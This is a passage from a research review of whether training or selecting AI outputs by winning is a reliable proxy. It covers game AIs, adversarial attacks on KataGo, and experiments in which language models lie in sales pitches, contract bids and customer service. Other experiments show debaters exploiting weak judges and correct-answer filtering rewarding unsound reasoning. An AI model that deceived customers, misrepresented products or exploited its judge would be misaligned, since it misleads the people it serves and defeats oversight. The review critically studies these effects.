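Players nevertheless perceived Cicero as less honest than the humans, judging 14.4% of its messages to be lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, correctly identifying only five in 2,276 messages between people. They also knew that a program was playing, which may have made them suspicious. A developer who used perceived honesty as the independent measure would have ranked Cicero below the humans, but using broken commitments would have reversed the ranking.

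The invented negotiators won more when they lied, but Cicero shows that a strong player need not rely on lying. However, Cicero differs from people in many respects, above all in tactics, so the comparison doesn't show whether deceitful people beat honest people of equal tactical strength, which a developer filtering human transcripts needs to know. It also doesn't show what a model would learn from training on the winners' messages.

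### AlphaGo's two policy networks

A component that wins more games by itself can be less useful inside a larger system. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. The researchers built two versions of its policy network, which assigns a probability to each possible move. They trained the first to imitate human experts, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. They trained the second, which started as a copy of the first, by having it play earlier versions of itself with winning as the only reward.

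The self-play network won more than 80% of its games against the human-imitating one when both chose moves without looking ahead. But AlphaGo looks ahead, and its search worked better with the human-imitating network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because human experts consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrates on the single best one.

The search rule makes this explanation plausible. At each step, the search explores the move with the highest value of

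Q + c × P / (1 + N)

where Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of times the search has already tried the move, and c is a constant. Suppose two moves have the same Q, and the network gives one a probability of 90% and the other 1%. The search will try the favourite about 90 times before it tries the alternative. With probabilities of 40% and 10%, it will do so after about four. A network that is usually right about the best move can therefore leave the search little chance to correct it when it is wrong.

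AlphaGo also used a value network, which estimates from a position who will win. This network worked better when it was trained on games played by the stronger self-play network than when it was based on the human-imitating network. This makes sense because the ideal estimate is the result under perfect play, and a stronger player comes closer to that. The 80% win rate was therefore a good guide to which network to use for this job, but not for another. A developer choosing a model to generate candidates for best-of-n could face a similar problem, since drawing many outputs helps little if they are nearly identical.

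Using wins as labels also caused a problem in training the value network. Silver and colleagues first trained it on all the positions in complete human games. Successive positions differ by one stone, and every position in a game has the same eventual winner, so each game supplies only one result however many moves it contains. As a result, the network memorised games instead of learning to judge positions. Its squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. When Silver and colleagues instead used 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

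### New partners in cooperative games

In cooperative games, players share a score, and developers often train an agent by having it play with copies of itself. The self-play score then measures how well the agent works with a partner that shares all its habits. In the card game Hanabi, for example, players can't see their own cards and depend on limited hints from each other. Two copies of an agent may learn to treat a hint about colour as an instruction to discard a card, which works perfectly between them but confuses any partner who hasn't learned this convention.

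*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares self-play scores with scores with new partners. In one kitchen of Overcooked V2, a game about preparing and delivering meals, agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 172 points with their own copies but 36 with agents from separate runs of the same training method. In four of the six kitchens, the average with agents from separate runs was below zero.

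Results for Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25, cover three kinds of new partner: agents from separate runs of the same method, bots trained on human games, and a bot that follows conventions popular with human players.

| Agent | Own copy | Separate runs | Bots trained on human games | Convention-following bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
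| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Program written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Same, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of self-play and a written program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

In the first four rows, the ranking by self-play score is the exact reverse of the ranking by score with the convention-following bot. The second row shows that an independent measure can also mislead. Adding randomness during training almost eliminated the gap between an agent's score with a copy of itself and its score with an agent from a separate training run, so an evaluator who tested only with separate runs would have thought the problem solved. But when paired with the bots trained on human games, these agents did slightly worse than ordinary self-play agents.

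An agent can score high in self-play and also cooperate well, as the last row shows. The hybrid trains a neural network by self-play while also pushing it to match the moves of a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote after reading the conventions. Its self-play scores are close to the best, and it scores highest with both kinds of bot.

The written programs come from coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code. Each agent had two hours to write a program to play the game and could test it only by self-play. It was told that the program should do well with independently written partners, and that the one with the highest self-play score might not be the best choice. The agents therefore used self-play to check for basic mistakes and their own judgement to make the final choice. In the Overcooked kitchen where the scores of self-play agents fell from 172 to 36,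 the scores of programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 200 to 196. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that shared knowledge from pretraining may have helped the programs work together. However, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, and its programs still beat every earlier method with partners from separate runs.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, changed the partners and the surroundings together. Their simplest task requires two agents to meet at one of two goals. Every training method they tried did well with familiar partners and familiar goal locations, so scores under those conditions didn't distinguish the methods. With new partners and new locations, self-play across many layouts scored only about half as high as their own method, which trains an agent with varied partners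 in varied layouts. They then had 73 people play Overcooked with agents from six methods, in random order. Their method scored highest, although its agents had never trained in those kitchens and agents from four of the other methods had.

### Unfamiliar opponents in Go

Go programs show a similar gap. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, is far better than people in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's strongest professional, became the first player to beat it in an official game, and he had a two-stone head start, according to 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

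Yet a much weaker style of play can beat KataGo almost every time. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program that learned to attack KataGo by playing against a fixed copy of it. The program lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring, a tactic that people can easily learn to defend against. One of the paper's authors, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help and beat several superhuman programs. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

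KataGo became strong through self-play, where its opponent never used this strategy. Its record was therefore good evidence of how well it would play against similar opponents, but poor evidence of how it would do in the worst case.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of the self-play training games from positions that arise in the attack. The resulting network never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that attacker further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose to 92%. One new attacker still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move. Another found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason.

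The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The final defender reliably beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which mainly processes local patterns, with a transformer. The ring attack beat the transformer too. For the first two defences, the win rate against known attackers had become a proxy for robustness, and the proxy failed once somebody trained a new attacker.

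Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is self-play itself, because an agent that plays only against itself may never explore such positions. But Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks without self-play, on a million games between strong human players. In a test based on 24 recorded games by the original attacker, the conventional network was vulnerable to the ring attack 70% of the time, and the other network, which mixed conventional and transformer layers, was vulnerable 24% of the time. Self-play is therefore probably not the only cause, and the type of network seems to matter somewhat.

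In ordinary games against versions of KataGo, the two networks won 54% and 61%. That gap is little indication that one was about three times as vulnerable as the other. The improvement was also measured against an existing attacker, and KataGo's defended networks passed that kind of test before new attackers beat them. In late 2025, *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* still cited these attacks as evidence of flaws in the strongest programs.

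### Comparing winners and training on them

Most of these studies test whether existing players who win are also good at something else. A developer who filters data needs to know how training on the winners' transcripts changes a model, and the answer can be different. In Diplomacy, for example, players assigned France win more often than players assigned Austria, but a model can't learn to be assigned France. Keeping only the winners' transcripts would give it more examples of playing France and fewer of playing Austria, which might hurt its play in some positions without making it any more or less honest.

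Paster and colleagues trained models on selected outcomes, but only in small games and with points as the only measure. Ju and colleagues trained on strong players' games but had no control, such as a network trained the same way on randomly chosen games, so their results can't show whether selecting strong players reduced or worsened the ring weakness.

Chirra and colleagues came closer to isolating the selection criterion in an experiment that kept the language model, tools and time limit fixed. They told one group of agents to write a program that cooperates with strangers, and told the other only to maximise the self-play score. In the second group, they also kept whichever program had the highest self-play score. Under this rule, more capable models scored higher in self-play, but the gap between those scores and their scores with partners from separate runs also grew. The experiment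 can't separate the effect of the selection rule from that of the instructions, because both changed. The language models also didn't learn from the winning programs.

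## Experiments that train models on winning outputs

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models on messages that had won a contest and measured whether the models then misled people more. The messages were sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The title refers to competitive success that sacrifices good behaviour.

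### From two messages to a training set

In the sales task, the model gets a product description from Amazon and an instruction to write a persuasive pitch that stays true to it. It writes two pitches, with reasoning before each. Twenty simulated customers read both, write down their thoughts and choose one. GPT-4o-mini plays all twenty from short character sketches, including one of Dorothy from The Wizard of Oz.

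For each of 1,024 products, El and Zou keep the pitch that most customers chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discard the other pitch. They then fine-tune the model on what they kept, a method called rejection fine-tuning, here with n = 2. In a second method, which they call text feedback, the model also learns to predict what the customers wrote about the two pitches.

El and Zou trained two models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. They measured success by how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%. To measure harm, they had GPT-4o answer yes-or-no questions about each message.

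GPT-4o treats any number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source text as disinformation, so it flags correct figures from other sources and misses false statements that don't include a number. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and a trained model wrote 80. For the populism question, GPT-4o looks for phrases such as "take back", which needn't be false. People checked 20 examples per question and agreed with GPT-4o on 18 for every question except unsafe encouragement, where they agreed on 16.

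| Share of messages with the problem | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Elections: invented figures | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
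| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media: invented figures | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

### Small rates and large percentages

After rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's rate of misrepresentation in sales pitches rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, a 57% relative increase, or about five more pitches in 1,024. Its win rate rose by only 0.08 percentage points. By contrast, the share of Llama's social media posts with invented figures fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after text feedback, and the posts won 52.4% of comparisons.

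The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs gains with harms that mostly come from different training runs. The 6.3% increase in sales came from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from Llama after text feedback, and amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. In elections, the 4.9% gain in vote share came from Llama after text feedback, but the 22.3% rise in disinformation and the 12.5% rise in populism came from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its vote share by only 2.4 points. Only the social media figures all come from one model and method, Qwen after text feedback: 7.5% more engagement, 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points of win rate, while the harms are relative increases, so readers can't compare them directly.

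Many of these changes could be due to chance. El and Zou ran each GPT-4o question three times, which shows how much the grader varies but not how much the results would vary between training runs. By a rough calculation that treats the 1,024 messages as independent, only three of the 20 changes in the table exceed two standard errors. Two are Qwen's increases in invented figures on social media, and the third is Llama's decrease after text feedback. Still, 18 of the 20 changes are increases, which would be surprising if training had no effect, even allowing for the baseline that the two methods share.

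El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. Averaged over models and methods, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populism by 19%, but invented figures in elections did not change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. With text feedback, Qwen's sales pitches gained 7.8 points and misrepresentation rose by 6%, compared with 0.5 points and 40% in the original experiments. If misrepresentation made Qwen's pitches win, the larger gain should have come with the larger rise in misrepresentation.

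The repeat also shows roughly how noisy the rates are. The untrained models get no information about the audience, so their rates should be about the same in both sets of experiments. But untrained Llama invented figures in 7.78% of social media posts in the first set and 5.86% in the second, a gap nearly as large as the fall after training. For untrained Qwen, the rates were 1.66% and 2.70%.

### The test with human buyers

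To check whether the gains were real, El and Zou showed people 49 pairs of pitches, each with one by untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback. The 38 people who passed the attention checks chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 judgements (56.2%), very close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers.

The reported p-value of 0.00016 understates the uncertainty because it treats the 925 judgements as independent, when each person judged about 25 pairs and up to 19 people judged each pair. The match with the simulation is still encouraging for anyone who wants to train sales models cheaply, but it provides little evidence about deception. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, 49 pitches would contain about one misleading example, too few to show whether people prefer misleading pitches.

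### The missing control arm

The full set of experiments in the appendices of *Moloch's Bargain* covers two models, three tasks, two training methods and two kinds of audience. None of the experiments trained a model on the losing messages, or on a random choice between winning and losing messages. El and Zou can therefore compare trained models only with untrained ones, which doesn't separate the effect of selecting winners from the effect of fine-tuning itself. A model might become less careful about its source text after fine-tuning on any of its own messages, winning or not.

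Selection may not explain the whole increase. Choosing one of two messages can at most double the frequency of a flaw, so a model that exactly reproduced the mix in its training data could at most double its rate. Qwen's rate of invented figures on social media rose 2.4-fold after rejection fine-tuning, from 1.66% to 3.97%. Either the untrained rate was low by chance, as the 2.70% in the second set suggests, or training did more than teach the model to reproduce what the audience chose.

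Selection could explain the rise in Qwen's sales misrepresentation if a misleading pitch beat an accurate one about 79% of the time. That is possible because a majority vote magnifies mild preferences. If each of 20 customers independently had a 60% chance of preferring the misleading pitch, the majority would choose it about 80% of the time.

El and Zou could test whether selection makes models more misleading without training another model. They could use the same GPT-4o questions to check both the kept and the discarded messages. If misleading messages were equally common in both groups, selection couldn't be the cause. Training a model on the discarded messages would then show how much effect fine-tuning has by itself.

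### Agents that rewrite their own strategies

Winning can also change an agent that isn't trained. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile with its true skills, costs and timelines. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders write. In one scenario, the client has $5,000 and needs a website in 14 days. One bidder would take 21 days and the other would charge at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants.

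After a session, the agent learns whether it won, reads the client's feedback, reflects on what it could have done better and rewrites its strategy. It does this once, and its weights stay the same. GPT-4o also audits the bidders' statements by comparing them with their private profiles.

When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. But 84–94% of their sessions already contained at least one false claim before any revision, and 90–98% did afterwards. The share of conversational turns with a false claim started lower, so it could rise further. It went from 64% to 78% for GPT-5 and from 40% to 60% for DeepSeek. This is evidence that the agents intensified an existing habit of deception, not that competition created it.

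The win rates are also hard to interpret. The client is instructed to name one of the two bidders, so the bidders' win rates should add up to 100%. In the contests with a single round of proposals, which supply the "before" figures, they add up to 16% at most.

Ying and colleagues told some agents not to lie. Some of these agents won very often, and Gemini won every time. They made false claims in fewer turns, but Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that weren't given this instruction. The researchers interpret the higher number as rhetorical effort, although their formula counts false claims. The result therefore doesn't show whether an honest bidder could win.

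Each agent in this experiment revises its strategy whatever the result, rather than winners being kept and losers discarded. This is closer to Goodhart's banks reacting to new rules than to filtering transcripts. The experiment also has no comparison group of agents that revise without learning the result. The prompt asks agents how they could "maximize your utility", which might by itself lead to more lying.

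### Selecting for opposite outcomes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares models trained the same way on data selected by opposite rules, which El and Zou do not do. It introduces KnownLieBench, a set of customer-service dialogues in which the agent's employer would rather not give the customer what it owes, such as a refund to their card. A neutral question first checks that the model knows what the company owes. The agent then reads a private note about saving the company money, which never mentions lying. Another model plays the customer and can look up the company's policy. GPT-5.1 grades the transcript and counts a lie only if it can quote a false statement by the agent.

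Llama-3.1-8B generated many dialogues, which were filtered in four ways to make training sets. One set kept the dialogues that ended as the company preferred, and another kept those in which the customer got what the company owed. The other two sets were selected using the grader's verdict on lying: one kept dialogues with a lie, and the other kept dialogues without one. The table shows how often the models lied on new cases after fine-tuning on these sets. Each pair of sets has its own baseline because the model without fine-tuning was tested twice.

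| Dialogues kept | Rate of lying | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, first test | 51% | |
| Company-favoured outcome | 52% | +1 (−8 to +9) |
| Outcome the company owed | 40% | −11 (−18 to −3) |
| Untrained model, second test | 47% | |
| Contained a lie | 52% | +5 (−4 to +13) |
| Contained no lie | 45% | −2 (−11 to +6) |

Selecting for company-favoured outcomes did not significantly raise lying, while selecting for owed outcomes reduced it. Keeping dialogues because they contained lies did not clearly raise lying either, even though that selection rule was the most likely to do so. The training was therefore probably too light to reveal a moderate increase, so these results do not show that rewarding a company's success is harmless.

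The company-favoured arm also had less to learn from, because only 10% of the untrained model's dialogues ended as the company preferred, compared with 49% that ended with the owed outcome. The interval still includes a rise of up to 9 points.

The direction of selection seems to matter somewhat. Including runs with two other training methods and some with a larger Qwen model, the experiments had seven honesty arms and seven company arms. Compared with their baselines, lying fell in all seven honesty arms and rose in six of the seven company arms. Most of these differences are small, and only the 11-point drop is statistically clear.

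KnownLieBench also shows how a missing control arm can mislead. In dialogues without any pressure to save money, the success rate of the model's lies rose from 41% to 77% after fine-tuning on dialogues that contained lies. It rose about as much, to 76%, after fine-tuning on dialogues without lies. Without that second result, the first would suggest that the model had learned from good liars. These estimates are imprecise, since the 95% interval for each increase runs from 11 points to more than 60.

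### Training debaters to win

Rewarding debaters for winning might favour truth, because each side has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tests whether training models to win makes their debates more useful to a judge. Two copies of a model debate a question about a short story, one defending the right answer and the other a plausible wrong one. The debaters can read the story, but the judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo, sees only the passages they quote. Each debater makes two speeches, and the judge then gives its confidence in each answer.

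An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote two alternative speeches defending the same answer, and the rest of the debate was played out after each. Training then made the model more likely to produce the speech that left the judge more confident in that answer, regardless of whether the answer was right. Because both speeches defend the same side, the model can't score well just by being assigned the easier side, much as comparing Diplomacy players who had the same country removes the advantage of playing France.

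The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% before this stage to 67% after it. The judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the model rose by 4 percentage points. Arnesen and colleagues also trained a "consultant", which argues for an assigned answer without an opponent. After training, the judge sided with the consultant 50% of the time, up from 36%, but became no more accurate. Both models had learned to win, so the difference in the judge's accuracy came from the format.

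After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this figure is very noisy, and nearly all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. When Arnesen and colleagues used an untrained GPT-4o as judge, its verdicts on the different debaters had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that training had partly fitted them to one particular judge.

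Most of the benefit of debate came from having evidence for both answers side by side, and rebuttal seems to have contributed little. The judge was right 77% of the time with debates, 75% of the time when it read speeches from two consultants who never saw each other's arguments, and 68% of the time with a single consultant. Debates with only one round of speeches, which gave no chance to reply, worked as well as those with two.

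Training the debaters to win made the pair more informative, but it didn't make either of them honest. Each debater argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the training makes it better at that too. A developer who trained an ordinary assistant on the winning speeches would teach it to argue persuasively for whatever side it is on. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers some reassurance, since it found that models were most persuasive when defending positions they held.

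*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a later experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment and says the critic exploited the judge by raising spurious objections.

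*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports a more favourable main result. It compares debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from an AI judge's scores. With the ordinary method, accuracy rose and later fell, as in the experiments with reward models. With debate, accuracy peaked higher and did not later decline.

### Self-play on simple games

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, found that training a model to win games can improve a quality with no obvious connection to the games. They trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card form of poker) and a simple negotiation game. The only reward was the result of each game. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and science, though the models had not been trained on any such problems. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on 25,000 games played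 by a larger model.

| Average score on eight benchmarks | Untrained | Imitated the larger model's games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have had little or no training in following instructions, and they gained the most. The last two had already had further training and gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Part of the base models' gain probably came from learning to give answers in a usable form. Before training, the smaller Qwen model won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player choosing moves at random won 24.5%.

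Liu and colleagues think that habits of reasoning carried over from the games to mathematics. According to GPT-4.1's classification of the reasoning, the models late in training worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions.

Training against an opponent that played at random led to collapse, and training against a fixed model produced early gains that then levelled off. The model trained against Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from winning none of its games against it to winning 62.5%, while the self-play model's win rate against a slightly earlier version of itself stayed between 50% and 53%. The self-play model still gained more in reasoning, so a developer who looked only at these win rates would have chosen the wrong run.

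Liu and colleagues also had to correct for the advantage of particular roles, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. They subtracted the average result for each role in each game, so a player got credit only for doing better than usual in that role. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning almost entirely, and their average benchmark score dropped from 44% to 40%.

### When winning carries the quality along

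Training on winning outputs selects for honesty only if false claims tend to lose, which depends largely on what the person or model choosing the winner can check. El and Zou's simulated customers choose between two pitches for the same product, and neither pitch points out errors in the other. These customers resemble the LLM judges that compare chat assistants. A made-up detail doesn't hurt a pitch unless the customer happens to find it suspicious. El and Zou suggest that real users might weaken the effect because they can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication.

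An opponent doesn't prevent false claims if it lacks evidence against them. In some of the contests that Ying and colleagues ran, bidders could question each other over several rounds, but neither could see the other's private profile and the client couldn't verify anything. When the instructions didn't mention deception, between 80% and 92% of sessions still contained a false claim. By contrast, the debaters that Arnesen and colleagues trained had both read the same story and had to rely on passages from it, so each could supply evidence against the other's case.

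KnownLieBench provides the most direct measurement, because it varies how readily the customer checks the agent's claims. Among the 11 models that lied most, the rate of lying stayed near 38% whatever the customer's initial trust. About 18% of the lies succeeded with distrustful customers, and about 58% with trusting ones. Dialogues that ended well for the company would therefore contain more lies if the customers were trusting, even though the agents lied about as often. The customer is a program with instructions about when to check, so the percentages may not apply to people.

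The judge also has to use the evidence it receives. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested models on code and logic problems and found that adding a critic helped only if the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge treated the criticisms as claims to verify. In the pairings where these conditions failed, the critic made no difference to accuracy, and the judge checked far less than it did without one. When debate helped, most of the benefit came from a single critique.

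Opponents that improve can help in a different way, by removing tricks that work only against a particular weakness, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison of self-play with a fixed opponent. But they remove only habits that lose games, and bluffing is part of good play in Kuhn poker, so stronger opponents would not train it away. The model that improved most in reasoning also raised its win rate in "Truth and Deception" against Gemini 2.0 Flash from 49.6% to 84.0%. Much of that rise may again come from learning to play properly, since an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 75.5%. Liu and colleagues did not test whether the trained model was less honest outside the games.

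## Experiments on filtering reasoning by correct answers

A correct-answer filter extracts the final answer from a worked solution, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference answer, without checking the reasoning. The correct answer is a proxy for the target quality, which may be sound reasoning or just higher accuracy in the trained model.

One error the filter can make is to keep a solution whose reasoning is unsound, which researchers call a false positive. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) gives a simple example. Jo was on page 60 of a 210-page book an hour ago, is now on page 90, and wants to know how much longer the book will take. A model wrote that Jo had read 60 − 90 = −30 pages in the past hour, then divided the remaining 120 pages by 30 and answered 4 hours. It got the right answer only because it dropped the minus sign.

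The other error is to discard a solution that would have been useful for training, such as a careful one with an arithmetic slip in the last line. Sometimes the answer was right and the checker rejected it anyway. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests for this by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms, so any rejection is the checker's mistake.

### How far the filter improves the reasoning

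Suppose a share p of a model's solutions to some problem are sound. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones with probability β. After filtering, the sound share is

pα / (pα + (1 − p)β)

Put another way, the filter multiplies the odds that a solution is sound by α/β. Some invented numbers show how much depends on β.

| | Sound before filtering | α | β | Sound after filtering |
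|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 50% | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Hard problem | 2% | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Hard problem, answer often recalled | 2% | 90% | 60% | 3% |

On the hard problem, the filter raises the share of sound solutions more than thirteenfold, but most of the solutions it keeps are still unsound. If a model trained on those solutions reproduced the new mix exactly, and α and β stayed the same, a second round would raise the sound share to 87%. In the last row, where the model can often give the correct answer without being able to derive it, a second round would raise the share to only about 4%.

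In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for a common reinforcement learning algorithm. If α is greater than β, rewarding only right answers makes sound reasoning more likely on average. They acknowledge that the condition can fail, for instance when a model has learned a flawed way of reasoning that happens to give the right answer.

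In *Beyond Correctness*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) used Claude to check 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of the solutions with correct answers, 26% had flawed reasoning. In one training example, the task is to find the minimum number of weighings needed to identify a counterfeit among four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams. The solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins, which can't balance whether or not a coin is fake. It still reaches the correct answer of two weighings.

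Ye and colleagues filter further with a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the solutions with correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, but discarding half at random would remove about 50%. The filter lowers the share of flawed solutions from 26% to about 18%.

### Six ways to be right for the wrong reasons

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators then went through its solutions to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and sorted the false positives into six types.

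| Type | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares the rule true for all n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After some confused working, writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that gives the maximum | 18 |
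| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finds x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these errors are more serious than others. A teacher might take off one mark for forgetting to check that x isn't zero, but a miracle step leaves the answer unsupported.

Mang and colleagues suspected that miracle steps come from recall. To test this, they made the model give a final answer with no working, collected its 64 most likely answers and checked whether the right one was among them. The right answer was there for 83% of the problems where the model had used a miracle step, and for 63% of the problems with other types of false positive. Lucky guessing can't easily explain rates this high. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), one of the four benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one about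 6% of the time.

The gap between 83% and 63% is weaker evidence. If the probe used the hand-sorted solutions, it included only 21 with miracle steps, and the gap is about two standard errors. Mang and colleagues also call the link to memorisation a correlation, since easier problems could produce the same pattern. But if they are right about memorisation, recalled answers belong in the last row of the first table, where filtering barely helps.

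They also tested four leading models of the time on 32 questions. The reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These results show that larger models can make the same kind of mistake, but not how often they do in general, because every question on the list was one where unsound reasoning was known to reach the right answer. The small model had answered each question correctly at least once in 32 attempts, with unsound reasoning every time.

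### Scoring the whole solution

Mang and colleagues propose rewarding the reasoning as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a rubric for each problem, with criteria aimed at the six types of error, such as an explicit check that a division is allowed. A 4-billion-parameter reward model then uses the problem and rubric to score the solution from 0 to 10. They trained a second copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with this score as the reward, keeping everything else the same as for the first model.

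On AIME 2024, the "verified" pass rate rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted, so it measures what the model can occasionally do, not its usual performance. The ordinary pass rate, which requires only a right answer, also rose, from about 58% to 84%. Much of the improvement therefore came from solving more problems, though the gap between the two rates also narrowed, from 31 points to 21.

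The mix of errors also changed. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and neglected preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to the model writing out more steps, which creates more chances for error.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the reward model and judged the final results, so its verdicts are not a fully independent measure. Mang and colleagues found that these verdicts agreed well with those of human experts and showed no sign of favouring the rubric-trained model, which makes a large bias unlikely. They lacked the resources to test whether the rubrics themselves help or whether any scoring by a model as strong as Gemini would have worked as well.

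The rubric score is also a proxy. Nearly 18% of solutions with a perfect score of 10 were false positives, compared with 98% of those that scored 0.

### Training on wrong answers

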